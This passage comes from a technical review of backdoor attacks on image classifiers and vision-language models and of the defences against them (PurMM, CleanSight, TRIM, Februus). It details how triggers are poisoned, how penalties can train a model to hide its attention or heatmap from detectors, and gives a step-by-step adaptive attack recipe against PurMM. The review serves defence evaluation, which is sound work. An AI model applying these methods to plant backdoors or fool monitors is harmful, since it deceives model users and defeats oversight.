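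Because single pieces work so well, there was a concern that some would still work after Neural Cleanse had disabled the full trigger, but none did. But Neural Cleanse repairs the model, so one successful repair affects all the pieces at once, whereas a purifier leaves the backdoor in the weights, and any redundant trigger it misses can still activate the backdoor. Lian and colleagues found no test of individual pieces in 15 papers that evaluated attacks or defences against DBA, and the same omission makes PurMM's result hard to interpret.

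### Faint triggers in training, stronger ones at test time

Another design deliberately makes a single trigger unreliable during training, then uses more triggers at test time. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, aimed it at defences that search the training data for poisoned images. These defences train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal representation of each image, because poisoned images usually form a separate cluster.

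Their adaptive patch attack needs only the ability to supply data. It uses four different patches:

1. Each poisoned training image gets one of the four patches, faded to between 20% and 50% opacity.
2. One-third of these images (150 in the main test on CIFAR-10) get the attacker's label.
3. The other two-thirds (300 images) keep their correct labels. Qi and colleagues call them regularisation samples.
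4. At test time, the attacker puts two of the patches on the same image at full opacity.

The correctly labelled images keep the model from learning that a faint patch alone indicates the attacker's class. Among the poisoned training images, a patch appears with that class label only a third of the time. To fit the training set, the model must also use the rest of the image, which makes its internal representations of poisoned images more like those of clean ones. Two opaque patches then provide stronger evidence for the attacker's class than any single training image did, and the attack succeeded on 97.5% of test images.

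Additive triggers would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that the patches are additive, because the attacker changes both their number and their opacity. One opaque patch might have been enough, in which case the two would be redundant at test time. If the model needs both, a purifier could stop the attack by removing either one.

A second attack in the same paper applies the idea to a faint picture blended into the whole image. Qi and colleagues cut the picture into 16 pieces, put a random half of them on each poisoned training image, and used all 16 at a higher opacity at test time. The attack succeeded on 76.5% of images, compared with 52.1% when each poisoned training image carried the full picture. Both versions included regularisation samples, which are training examples that oppose the backdoor. Partial triggers in training can therefore make the complete trigger more effective,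 at least when such samples are present.

The regularisation samples hid the attack, not the use of several patches. Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same patches in training and at test time but without these samples. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences they tested, found 94.7% of the images with the attacker's label in the control and none when the samples were included. The patch attack was less effective in some other settings. Its ASR was only 63.6% with another network on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs it was 63.1%, even though Qi and colleagues had poisoned a larger share of the training images to raise it. They also used a different pair of patches at test time for the traffic signs.

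Other kinds of defence did better against the patch attack. Neural Cleanse reduced its ASR to 2.2%. STRIP, which overlays an input with other images and flags it if the prediction hardly varies, caught 99.9% of triggered inputs at test time while rejecting 10% of clean ones. When Qi and colleagues used STRIP to search the training data instead, it found only 21.3% of the poisoned images, because the training triggers were fainter than those the attacker needed at test time. The attacker could evade STRIP by choosing less conspicuous test-time triggers, but this would lower the ASR.

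PurMM and CleanSight also work at test time, so their inputs would contain the two opaque patches. An attack's success at hiding poisoned training data is therefore weak evidence that it would escape them. Qi and colleagues tested classifiers and didn't measure attention, so regularisation samples might also reduce the attention a vision-language model gives to the triggers.

### Removing one region at a time

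For a defender who measures a region's effect on the answer instead of its attention, the way triggers combine determines whether they can be found at all. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduced in September 2026, is a defence of this kind for image classifiers. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so a customer with no access to the model's internal values could run it. It works as follows:

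1. A general-purpose segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into regions. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because this is probably the main object or the background.
2. TRIM fills in one of the remaining regions with plausible content and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It does this separately for each region. For small images it copies colours inward from the region's surroundings, and for larger ones it uses Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model.
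3. It classifies each altered image and flags the region if the predicted class has changed.
4. It merges all the flagged regions, fills them in together on the original image, and classifies the result.

If f is the classifier, the test in step 3 is:

flag region i if f(image with region i filled in) ≠ f(original image)

Redundant triggers defeat this test. Suppose an image has two triggers, each of which leads to the same class on its own. When TRIM fills in one, the other keeps the prediction the same. TRIM therefore flags neither region and has nothing to remove, so the attack succeeds. With cooperating triggers, filling in either one changes the prediction, and TRIM flags both.

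Additive triggers can also escape detection. If an image has three and the model needs any two, removing one never changes the answer. In general, when the triggers are equally strong, having one more than the attack needs hides all of them from this test. If they are unequal, TRIM can still succeed by finding one that the attack needs. With weights of 5, 3 and 3 and a threshold of 7, it would flag only the first, but removing that trigger would stop the attack because the other two add up to only 6.

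Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that if one trigger dominates, removing a weaker one may leave the prediction unchanged. They also list as a limitation that triggers can interact so that removing any single one does not change the prediction in a new image.

They expect TRIM's memory to help. To save time, TRIM stores a numerical description of each region it has tested and the verdict, then reuses the verdict when a similar enough region appears in a later image. If it has already identified the dominant trigger, it can concentrate on the other regions when that trigger appears again. This doesn't help if the attacker always uses two equally effective triggers, because TRIM never identifies the first one.

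The memory could even make TRIM easier to attack. According to the paper, TRIM stores a region as benign if filling it in doesn't change the prediction. An attacker could therefore submit an image with two redundant triggers, and TRIM would store both as benign. A later image with only one of them might then pass untested, although TRIM would have caught that image if it had come first. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

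### TRIM's results with several triggers

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger relevant here. All figures are percentages.

| Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with TRIM | Clean performance with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 97.17 | 3.30 | 87.22 |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56 | 3.45 | 84.13 |
| Distributed (DBA) | 88.21 | 2.03 | 84.56 |
| Input-aware | 98.12 | 16.34 | 86.03 |

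The seemingly reassuring two-trigger result can't have come from fully redundant triggers that TRIM tested one at a time, because TRIM would then have found nothing and ASR would have stayed near 91.56%. Filling in one region must usually have changed the prediction, unless TRIM already had one of the triggers in its memory from earlier images. The paper doesn't report how often each trigger worked alone, which would help distinguish these explanations.

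The triggers may also have had different target classes. In a demonstration on German traffic signs, a yellow square makes the model classify a 30 speed-limit sign as 50, and adding a second patch changes the prediction to 80. If the targets differed, removing the dominant trigger would change the prediction even if the other trigger then took over. TRIM would flag the dominant trigger but leave the other in the image, where it could still cause a wrong prediction. If ASR counts only the first target, this error would count as a success for the defence. Recovery performance would show the error, but the paper doesn't report it for the two-trigger test.

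The paper also describes the final step inconsistently. The main text says that TRIM fills in all the flagged regions together, but the appendix says that its single pass removes only the first trigger it detects. If the appendix is correct, any other trigger that can work alone would survive.

The low ASR for distributed triggers fits Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's explanation that removing some pieces weakens the whole trigger. It seems to conflict with Lian and colleagues' finding that a single piece often works almost as well as the full trigger. If so, removing one piece shouldn't change the model's output. Training may explain the difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe ordinary training on a poisoned dataset and mention no federated participants. If their poisoned images contained the complete pattern, the pieces probably depended on each other more. The segmentation model may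 also have put several closely spaced pieces in the same region, so that TRIM removed them together.

Input-aware attacks use a generator to produce a new trigger pattern for each image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the higher ASR to these patterns being harder to isolate and less likely to match anything in TRIM's memory, so the 16.34% is not evidence about the effect of using more triggers.

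### Finding redundant triggers

TRIM could find a redundant pair by filling in two regions at a time. This would take little computation on CIFAR-10, where an image has about four candidate regions and therefore six pairs. An ImageNet-10 image has about 52 regions, which make 1,326 pairs and 22,100 sets of three. By the paper's timings, one test takes about 0.06 seconds with the fast filling method and a ResNet-50 classifier, so testing all the pairs would take around 80 seconds per image, and testing all the sets of three would take about 22 minutes.

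SentiNet's test avoids this growth by pasting a suspicious region onto clean images. A redundant trigger changes the model's predictions on those images by itself, regardless of what else was in the original image. The test's weakness is the reverse of TRIM's, because pasting one of two cooperating triggers onto a clean image has no effect. A defender would have to use both removal and pasting to cover redundant and cooperating triggers, since removal shows whether a region is necessary for the attack and pasting shows whether it is sufficient. Pasting also requires a set of clean images, which TRIM was designed to do without.

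Attention-based localisers such as PurMM's and CleanSight's can flag both triggers at once because they don't depend on a change in the model's answer. The second trigger draws some attention away from the first, but the first still produces a peak, even though removing it alone would leave the answer unchanged. This is an advantage over TRIM against redundant triggers, and it may explain why using several identical squares helped the attack so little against PurMM.

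The advantage disappears if a strong decoy hides a weaker trigger that works alone. But once the localiser has removed the decoy, the weaker trigger has no backup, so a removal test might find it. A defender with access to the model could therefore erase everything that attention highlights and then check the remaining regions one at a time. In a vision-language model, removing harmless content can also alter a caption, so the check would have to distinguish the end of an attack from an ordinary change in wording. None of these papers tests this combination.

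## Training a model to hide its attention to the trigger

An attacker who can only supply data has to accept whatever attention the triggers draw after training. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can add a term to the loss that pushes this attention down:

training loss = error on the answers + λ × (attention that would reveal the trigger)

The first part of the loss trains the model to answer clean questions correctly and to give the attacker's answer on triggered images. The second part grows as the attention on triggered images looks more suspicious, and the attacker chooses its weight, λ. The trigger still stands out if λ is too small, but the model may fail to learn the backdoor if λ is too large.

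Penalizing attention to the triggers during training could, in principle, help a dispersed attack far more than adding triggers would. By the contrast formula, three small squares that share half of the image's attention have a contrast of 47. If training cut their share to 5%, the contrast would fall to about 2.5. The main text of *PurMM* reports no attack with such a penalty. The CleanSight tests include such penalties, but not on several patches in one image.

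### Three penalties against CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how CleanSight detects triggered images and chooses tokens to remove. They tried three changes to the training loss:

- The ratio penalty lowers the ratio of image attention to prompt attention until it is close to the level on clean images.
- The distance penalty also lowers the detector's final score, which measures how far an image's ratios are from normal.
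- The uniformity penalty pushes the attention on visual tokens towards an even spread, so that no token stands out when CleanSight decides what to remove.

They combined each penalty with three attacks on LLaVA-7B, using VQAv2. One attack uses a patch, and another blends a faint picture into the whole image. The third, ISSBA, hides a short coded message in an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The table's figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of triggered images that CleanSight's detector caught.

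| Penalty | Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with CleanSight | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Patch | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ratio | Blended | 99.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Ratio | ISSBA | 98.4 | 7.4 | 93 |
| Distance | Patch | 88.4 | 0 | 95 |
| Distance | Blended | 98.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Distance | ISSBA | 52.7 | 4.2 | 92 |
| Uniformity | Patch | 89.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Uniformity | Blended | 97.6 | 0 | 100 |
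| Uniformity | ISSBA | 100 | 0 | 100 |

CleanSight reduced ASR to zero in seven of the nine cases. The two exceptions, with ASRs of 4.2% and 7.4%, both involve ISSBA. The 4.2% is partly due to a weak attack, because the backdoor worked on only 52.7% of triggered images before any defence. The 7.4% is a clearer gain for the attacker. Without a penalty, ISSBA had an ASR of 98.8% on the undefended model and zero with CleanSight, so the ratio penalty let some attacks through while barely weakening the backdoor.

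Zhang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor has to redirect attention to the trigger, and that this "cannot be fully concealed without simultaneously destroying the backdoor itself". The evidence for this is nine training runs, and some of them count against it. If the conclusion did hold generally, it would also answer most of the question about dispersed triggers, because any working trigger would leave a visible trace somewhere.

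### The images that the detector missed

Hiding the attention apparently didn't destroy the ISSBA backdoor, because the attack still succeeded on triggered images that passed the detector. Under the ratio penalty, the detector missed about 7% of triggered images and the attack succeeded on 7.4%, so the backdoor probably worked on nearly every image that got through. Under the distance penalty, the detector missed about 8% and the attack succeeded on 4.2%. That is roughly half of the missed images, about the same as the success rate with no defence.

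This calculation assumes that all the successful attacks were on images the detector missed. The paper doesn't break them down this way, but the assumption is reasonable because ASR was zero in every run in which the detector caught everything.

With the patch, by contrast, the detector missed 5% of images under the distance penalty, but none of the attacks succeeded. If passing the detector were unrelated to whether the backdoor worked, about 4.4% should have succeeded. Even without a defence, the backdoor failed on 11.6% of patched images, and the missed images were probably among those. So for the patch, the attack failed when attention looked normal, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

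A separate experiment with less poisoned data gave results like ISSBA's without using a penalty. When only 1% of the training examples carried a trigger, the blended attack had an ASR of 87.5% without a defence and 2.7% with CleanSight. The detector missed 3% of the triggered images. For ISSBA, it also missed 3%, and ASR fell from 57.0% to 2.3%. Most of the missed images still seem to have produced the attacker's answer. When only 0.1% of the training examples carried a trigger, none of the three backdoors worked.

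An image passes the detector if its score is below the 99th percentile for clean images, so the trigger could still be drawing somewhat more attention than the background. The word "fully" in the claim may therefore be literally correct. But an attacker only needs to hide enough of that attention to stay under the defender's threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the penalties weaken the attack, which would be a sign of the conflict they describe. The attack did weaken in three of the nine runs (the patch with the distance penalty, the patch with the uniformity penalty, and ISSBA with the distance penalty). In the other six, ASR on the undefended model stayed above 97%. The ratio penalty hardly weakened the attacks, and the detector still caught every patched and blended image. Perhaps the model couldn't learn the backdoor with a lower ratio, or perhaps λ was too small. An attacker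 who has lost no ASR can raise λ and try again, but the paper doesn't report the values of λ it used or results for a range of values.

In one respect, these failures are good evidence for the defence. The detector checks attention only in layers 10 to 12, and the model has 20 layers after those. A penalised model could have kept its attention normal in the three checked layers and attended to the trigger in a later one. With the patch and the blended picture, training evidently didn't produce this behaviour.

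The attacker's limited access may be part of the reason. The paper tunes only the connector by default and mentions no other arrangement for the adaptive tests. An attacker who can't change the attention matrices may find it very hard to hide a trigger from three layers while keeping it readable in the rest. LoRA would let the attacker change them, and some LoRA backdoors survived CleanSight even without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.08% for the patch and 3.02% for ISSBA. The obvious next attack is to combine LoRA with a penalty, but the paper reports no such run.

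### Why uniform attention failed

The uniformity penalty is the closest of the three to dispersal, because both are meant to remove peaks from the attention map. It failed, with an ASR of zero for all three attacks. But the failure is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how even the attention became.

Forcing the attention to be uniform had disabled the backdoor in an ordinary backdoored model. In the penalised models, the backdoor still succeeded on 89.4% to 100% of triggered images without a defence. If the penalty did make their attention nearly uniform, these models would have learned to do without uneven attention, and would be counterexamples to the idea that a backdoor needs it.

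Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the attention stayed uneven because the model must eventually attend to features of the trigger, and that the remaining signal is enough for CleanSight to find it. If so, the experiment shows that this penalty didn't produce uniform attention, but it can't show what would happen if an attacker achieved it.

Whether evenly spread attention would protect a trigger from CleanSight depends on the removal threshold, τ. By the earlier calculation, a single head with evenly spread attention puts all 576 visual tokens over the threshold if it gives the image more than about 5.8% of its attention at τ = 0.0001, or 58% at τ = 0.001. If a head gives the image 30%, each token gets about 0.0005. CleanSight would then erase the entire image, including the trigger, at the lower threshold, but would remove nothing at the higher one, and the attack would go ahead.

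So CleanSight may have stopped the uniformity attack by erasing nearly the whole image, without locating the trigger. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the paper doesn't report which threshold the adaptive tests used or how many tokens CleanSight removed in them. The attacks still worked after 90% of the tokens were removed at random, so CleanSight would have had to remove either almost all the tokens or the particular ones the attack depended on.

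Erasing the image after layer 12 might do less damage than it seems, because the question's tokens already carry some of the image's content by then. Pruning every clean image lowered VQAv2 scores by only about 9 to 14 points. Recovery performance in the adaptive tests would show how much the model could still answer, but their table lists only ASR and detection rates.

The uniformity penalty also didn't help the attacker evade the earlier detection stage, where the detector flagged every triggered image in all three runs. Spreading attention over the image doesn't by itself lower the detector's score. A serious attempt would combine both penalties in one training run, using the distance penalty to avoid detection and the uniformity penalty as a fallback, but the paper tests them only separately.

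### Attention and influence

Research on language models gives a reason to doubt that a model must attend visibly to whatever it uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text classifiers to rely on certain words while showing little attention to them. In one task, the model predicted a person's occupation from a short biography in which gendered words were useful clues. The training loss included this penalty:

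penalty = −λ × log(1 − share of attention on the designated words)

The training penalty is close to zero when the designated words get almost no attention, and rises steeply as their share of attention approaches 1. The trained models gave these words very little attention and lost little accuracy, but still depended on them. The altered attention maps misled people who saw them about whether the model was using gender.

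Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the models kept using the designated words while paying them little attention. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, copied information from those words into neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers blocked all attention to the designated words, the network still classified almost every example correctly on one of the tasks. A simpler network could not copy information between words, so it gave the designated words larger vectors to make up for their small attention weights.

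The second method works because attention is only half of a token's contribution. A third learned matrix, the value matrix, turns each token's vector into a value vector v, and the output of an attention head is a weighted sum of these:

head output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A token with an attention weight of 0.002 and a value vector of length 100 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. An attention map would show a hundredfold difference between them. Attention sinks, by contrast, have high weights but little effect on the answer.

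Researchers had already been arguing about whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternatives don't make the learned weights meaningless, and showed that the alternatives did poorly when used to guide a simpler model. For a defender, it matters whether the model's training rewarded a misleading attention map. The flattening experiment on CleanSight's models is strong evidence about models that nobody has tried to disguise, because changing their attention stopped the backdoor. It doesn't rule out training a model whose backdoor works differently.

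How much of this carries over to a vision-language model depends on what the attacker can change. Pruthi and colleagues could train the whole network. In LLaVA-1.5, an attacker who tunes only the connector can't enlarge the trigger's contribution just by making its vectors longer, because the language model rescales every token's vector to a standard size before computing attention. The attacker would need to find a vector direction that the fixed key matrix shrinks to almost nothing and the fixed value matrix amplifies. An attacker with LoRA modules on the value matrix could enlarge the trigger's contribution directly.

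Copying the trigger's information to other tokens looks more practical. The random-removal experiment suggests that some of it reaches other parts of the image even without a penalty. Training with a penalty would favor spreading more of it. The last token could then receive it from many background tokens, or from the words of the question.

CleanSight might still detect the attack. If the trigger's information moved to the prompt tokens, the ratio of image attention to prompt attention could fall below normal, and CleanSight's distance rises for low ratios as well as high ones. If the information stayed in the background tokens, total attention to the image might still rise. The text experiments therefore show that a model can use a token without visibly attending to it, but not that an attacker could evade CleanSight. The nine runs against CleanSight are more relevant to that question,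 and most of them favour the defence.

A defender could close part of the gap by measuring each token's contribution instead of its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring this by the length of the weighted vector, aⱼvⱼ. A localiser that clustered these lengths would catch a trigger with a small weight and a large value vector, and would probably ignore most attention sinks. It would not help once the trigger's information has moved to other tokens.

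### Penalising a heatmap

Defences that use Grad-CAM face the same kind of attacker. Doan and colleagues tested one against Februus by adding the size of the heatmap on triggered images to the training loss:

training loss = classification error + γ × (length of the Grad-CAM heatmap on triggered images)²

Doan and colleagues trained models on Belgian traffic signs with different values of γ. Small values had little or no effect on Februus's ability to remove the trigger. Large values lowered the classifier's accuracy and the ASR. The model's average confidence in its predictions also fell below 20%, which they point out a defender could treat as a sign of tampering. They concede that this kind of training might evade removal, but only by lowering the ASR or leaving further signs of the attack.

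The cost may come largely from the choice of penalty. The classifier in this test was a ResNet-18, which in its standard form averages each feature map and then adds up the averages with fixed weights to get a class score. For a network of this type, the cells of the Grad-CAM heatmap, before negative values become zero, add up to:

sum of the heat over all cells = class score − a constant

Shrinking the whole heatmap therefore shrinks the evidence for the predicted class. The backdoor needs a high score for the attacker's class, so a penalty on the heatmap's total size works against it, and the low confidence follows almost directly from the formula. The penalty can also shrink the heatmap without hiding the trigger, because Februus rescales every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. Halving the values over the trigger makes no difference if the values over the rest of the image are halved too.

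A better attack would keep the total heat unchanged but move it away from the trigger. Doan and colleagues report training the heatmap to avoid the trigger or to look random, and say they saw similar trends. These are the more informative tests, but the main text gives no figures for them. Research outside the backdoor literature suggests that moving the heat need not harm performance so much. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned ordinary image classifiers with a penalty on the heatmap itself. This drastically changed the Grad-CAM maps across a whole validation set with little loss of accuracy. The result shows that a model can stay accurate while its heatmap becomes misleading, but not that a trigger can be hidden this way, because these models had no backdoor.

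An attacker can also try to mislead Grad-CAM without changing the training, by adding computed noise to the triggered image. In Doan and colleagues' test, this moved the heatmap away from the trigger only when the noise was strong, above 0.15 on the paper's scale. At that strength, the trigger also no longer affected the classifier, so the attack failed. Doan and colleagues didn't test noise restricted to the trigger itself, which would be more practical for someone carrying a printed sticker. They cite SentiNet's experiments, in which altering a local patch only drew the heatmap towards it, and leave the question open.

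The oversized and split triggers described earlier were attacks on the restoration step by an attacker who knows how that step works but can't interfere with its training.

In the attack that did best against Februus, which did not target the heatmap, Doan and colleagues trained a face-recognition model to respond to the trigger only on photographs of 50 of its 170 people. Februus reduced ASR on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%, whereas in its other tests it reduced ASR to nearly zero. Accuracy on the repaired images was 83.61%. Doan and colleagues say they could have lowered ASR further by accepting a greater loss of performance.

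The relative cut may explain this. The backdoor depends on both the trigger and the face, so the heatmap probably gives weight to both. If part of the face is the hottest point, some of the trigger may fall below the cut and stay in the image. Doan and colleagues don't offer this explanation or report how the heat was divided, but the explanation fits their remark that a stronger setting would have stopped more attacks. It also suggests that an attacker could hide a trigger indirectly, by making its effect depend on something the model already attends to.

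### Triggers placed where the model already looks

A simpler version of this idea is to put the trigger on top of the main object. The model already attends to that region, so the trigger may not change the attention map much. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested such a trigger against their own defence, NAD. On CIFAR-10, where the object is usually in the middle of the picture, they moved a black-and-white square from the corner to the centre and faded it to different strengths.

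NAD uses the word "attention" for something other than the weights in a language model. In a convolutional network, it squares the values of all the feature maps at each position and adds them up:

attention(i, j) = A₁(i, j)² + A₂(i, j)² + … + Aₖ(i, j)²

The defence first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on a small set of clean images, 5% of the training data in the main tests. It then trains the original classifier on the same images while making its attention maps more like the copy's. The table compares the ASR (%) after NAD with the ASR after fine-tuning alone.

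| Strength of the centred trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85 | 7.51 | 4.92 |
| 0.5 | 99.87 | 7.65 | 3.98 |
| 0.8 | 99.97 | 12.65 | 4.08 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 90.77 | 5.83 |

Placing the full-strength trigger in the center made a large difference to fine-tuning, which had reduced ASR to 17.18% with a trigger in the corner. It made little difference to NAD, which left an ASR of 4.77% with the corner trigger. However, Li and colleagues had to double the weight on matching the attention maps for the full-strength trigger, and NAD lowered clean accuracy by two to four percentage points in these tests.

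This is weak evidence about purifiers. NAD repairs the model's weights without having to find the trigger in an image, so it can succeed even if the attention map doesn't reveal the trigger at all. Li and colleagues also don't report how much the central position reduced the shift in attention.

Two other experiments are more relevant. In Doan and colleagues' main test on Belgian signs, the trigger was a flower sticker in the middle of the sign, where a sign classifier should attend, and Februus reduced its ASR from 100% to 0.12%. PurMM's default trigger was also at the centre of the image, although ScienceQA questions aren't always about the centre of the diagram. In these cases, overlapping with ordinary content did not hide a strong local trigger, probably because the trigger was still much hotter than the object around it.

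An attacker can go further and build the trigger out of the object's own features. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, describes an attack on image classifiers that works in four steps:

1. A pretrained copy of the target model extracts feature maps from a clean image, from simple edges and colours up to abstract features of the object.
2. A small network scores how important each of the most abstract maps is, and the attack strengthens the important ones and weakens the others. These altered maps are the trigger.
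3. A second network draws a new image that has the altered abstract features but keeps the original edges and colours.
4. The attacker adds such images to the training data with the target label.

The network in step 3 learns to keep the new image close to the original while bringing the new image's abstract features close to the altered ones. The new image looks almost the same as the original to a person. The trigger differs from image to image because it comes from each image's own content. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and poison some data (10% in the main tests), but doesn't control the training. ASR was at least 99.8% on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs.

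Chen compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for clean and triggered images. In both, the heat fell on the main object, and the triggered images had no separate hot region. Chen therefore claims resistance to Februus, but reports no ASR with Februus running. A defence can destroy a trigger without locating it. Februus removes the hottest part of every image, which here would be part of the object. Because the object also carries much of the altered content, this removal might both stop the attack and deprive the classifier of the evidence for the correct answer. Only ASR and recovery performance after purification would show whether either happened.

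Like the trigger in Chen's attack, ISSBA's trigger fills the image and changes with each picture. ISSBA was the only attack to get past CleanSight in the penalty tests. Patches failed every time, and CleanSight also completely stopped the blended picture, which fills the image too. Covering the whole image therefore isn't sufficient, but these results are weak evidence that an attacker who wants to hide attention would do better to spread the trigger through the whole image than to add a few more patches.

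### Checking the weights instead

A defender who doesn't trust the attention map can look for the backdoor in the weights. Yang and colleagues' method removes unusual directions from the connector's update and assumes the same attacker as CleanSight. It doesn't use attention, so a penalty on attention can affect it only by changing what the connector learns.

Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the attack by removing the unusual direction. When they instead kept only that direction, the ASR was low, so the backdoor also depends on the ordinary directions that the model uses for its task. The defender's clean reference needs little training. Two training steps on batches of eight clean examples gave almost the same direction as a fully trained clean model would have, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

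Two of the six attacks tested, TrojVLM and VLOOD, already add terms to the training loss, and the unusual direction still appeared. But those terms keep the model's answers natural and aren't designed to hide anything from a defender. An attacker who knows this method could penalise the angle between the backdoored update and a clean one, as the attacker in CleanSight's tests penalised the attention ratio. Combining both penalties would be harder, since the connector would have to satisfy two constraints while learning the task and the backdoor.

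## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most papers on defences now include an adaptive attack, but that alone is weak evidence that a defence will hold up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, computed changes that make a model give a wrong answer. All thirteen came from leading machine-learning conferences, and almost all had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. The paper's attacks defeated every one, and most of the defences added no robustness over an undefended baseline.

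They needed no new techniques to do this, so they blame the way developers had run the original tests. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence depended on, and wrote a loss function to target it. When an attack failed, they used what they learned to improve it. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated.

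An adaptive test is informative only if the attack targets the part the defence depends on and the testers tune the attack until further changes stop improving it.

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. None of the thirteen defended against backdoors. Still, the pattern seems to have lasted. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites Tramèr and colleagues and two earlier re-evaluations in describing a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. It makes a partial exception for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. That method has held up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

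Tuning a backdoor attack to beat a defence takes more computation than tuning an attack on a fixed model. Someone attacking a fixed model can adjust one image a thousand times and check the result after each step, but a backdoor attacker has to fine-tune the model again for every attempt. Testers are therefore likely to stop early, and a failed attack may only mean that they made few attempts.

### Aiming at the right part

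PurMM depends on k-means putting every trigger in the top group in at least one deep layer. Two identical squares are a weak test of this step, because k-means tends to put equally strong triggers in the same group. Jiang and colleagues don't describe changing the attack after seeing its results.

Doan and colleagues took several of their attacks on Februus from the paper on Neural Cleanse, a different kind of defence. This is close to the reuse of attacks that Tramèr and colleagues criticise, but Doan and colleagues also designed attacks on Februus's own heatmap and restoration step.

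CleanSight's adaptive tests come closer to the standard, because each penalty acts on a quantity that the defence uses. But an attacker can minimise the uniformity penalty and still fail, because perfectly even attention can lead CleanSight to remove every visual token at its lower threshold. The penalty on the size of Februus's heatmap has a similar flaw, because Februus rescales every heatmap before using it.

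A better-aimed test of dispersal against PurMM would try to separate a strong trigger from a faint one:

1. Poison the training images with one square each, in varying positions and at varying opacities, so that even a faint square works alone.
2. On a set of images kept for tuning, stamp one strong square and one faint one, run PurMM, and record which of the 16 deep layers flag the faint one.
3. Adjust the opacity, size and position of both squares until ASR after purification stops rising.
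4. If some layers still flag the faint square, fine-tune again with a penalty on the attention it gets in those layers.
5. Measure the final ASR on images that played no part in the tuning.

An attacker who only supplies data could do everything except step 4. That step also has a technical difficulty, because k-means makes all-or-nothing assignments and training needs a function that changes smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard workaround, which is to run the real defence as usual but substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. With two groups, k-means puts a token in the top group if its attention is above the midpoint between the two group means, so the penalty could be:

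penalty = sum over deep layers of max(0, highest attention on a faint-trigger token − midpoint)

If the penalty reaches zero in all 16 layers, no deep layer flags the faint square, and the square stays in the image as long as it is far enough from anything else that PurMM flags. Minimising this penalty therefore leads to evasion, unlike minimising the uniformity penalty. But it may also make the model lose the backdoor, so the tester has to measure ASR without the defence as well.

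### What a test of dispersal should measure

An ASR after purification can be low for several reasons, and only some of them are to the credit of the defence. A good test would report enough to distinguish them:

- ASR with and without the defence, for the same arrangement of triggers. Without the second figure, a weak attack looks like a strong defence.
- The number, size and relative strength of the triggers, varied one at a time. Extra triggers lower the contrast, smaller ones fill less of each token, and unequal ones can end up in different clusters. PurMM's test changes number and placement together, so it can't separate their effects.
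- ASR with each trigger alone. This shows whether the purifier has to remove every trigger or only one of them.
- The share of trigger tokens that the defence locates. Testers know where they put the triggers, so they can compute this at almost no cost. It shows whether the attack failed because the defence found the triggers or for some other reason.
- The area that the defence erases, on both triggered and clean images. A defence that flags the whole image also locates every trigger.
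- Clean performance with and without the defence. Extra triggers can make the model worse before any purifier runs.
- Recovery performance. If a trigger covers the evidence for the correct answer, the purifier can stop the attack and still leave the model unable to answer.
- The result of at least one other defence against the same attack. If every defence stops it, the attack may just be weak.
- Several training runs with different random seeds, and confidence intervals. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed can produce a model with a different ASR.

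Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for TRIM show why two of these measurements are useful. With TRIM, clean accuracy was 3.09 points lower for the model with two triggers than for the model with one. But the two models already differed by 1.56 points without TRIM (91.29% and 89.73%), so TRIM accounts for only about half of the gap.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested other defences against the two-trigger attack. With ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads its edges, the attack success rate was 7.42% with one trigger and 38.50% with two. With ZIP it rose from 5.56% to 19.80%, and with TRIM only from 3.30% to 3.45%. TRIM's result is more impressive given how much a second trigger helped the attacker against ShrinkPad and ZIP. However, neither of those defences uses attention, so the comparison doesn't show how a second trigger affects an attention-based localiser.

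### How much a single run can show

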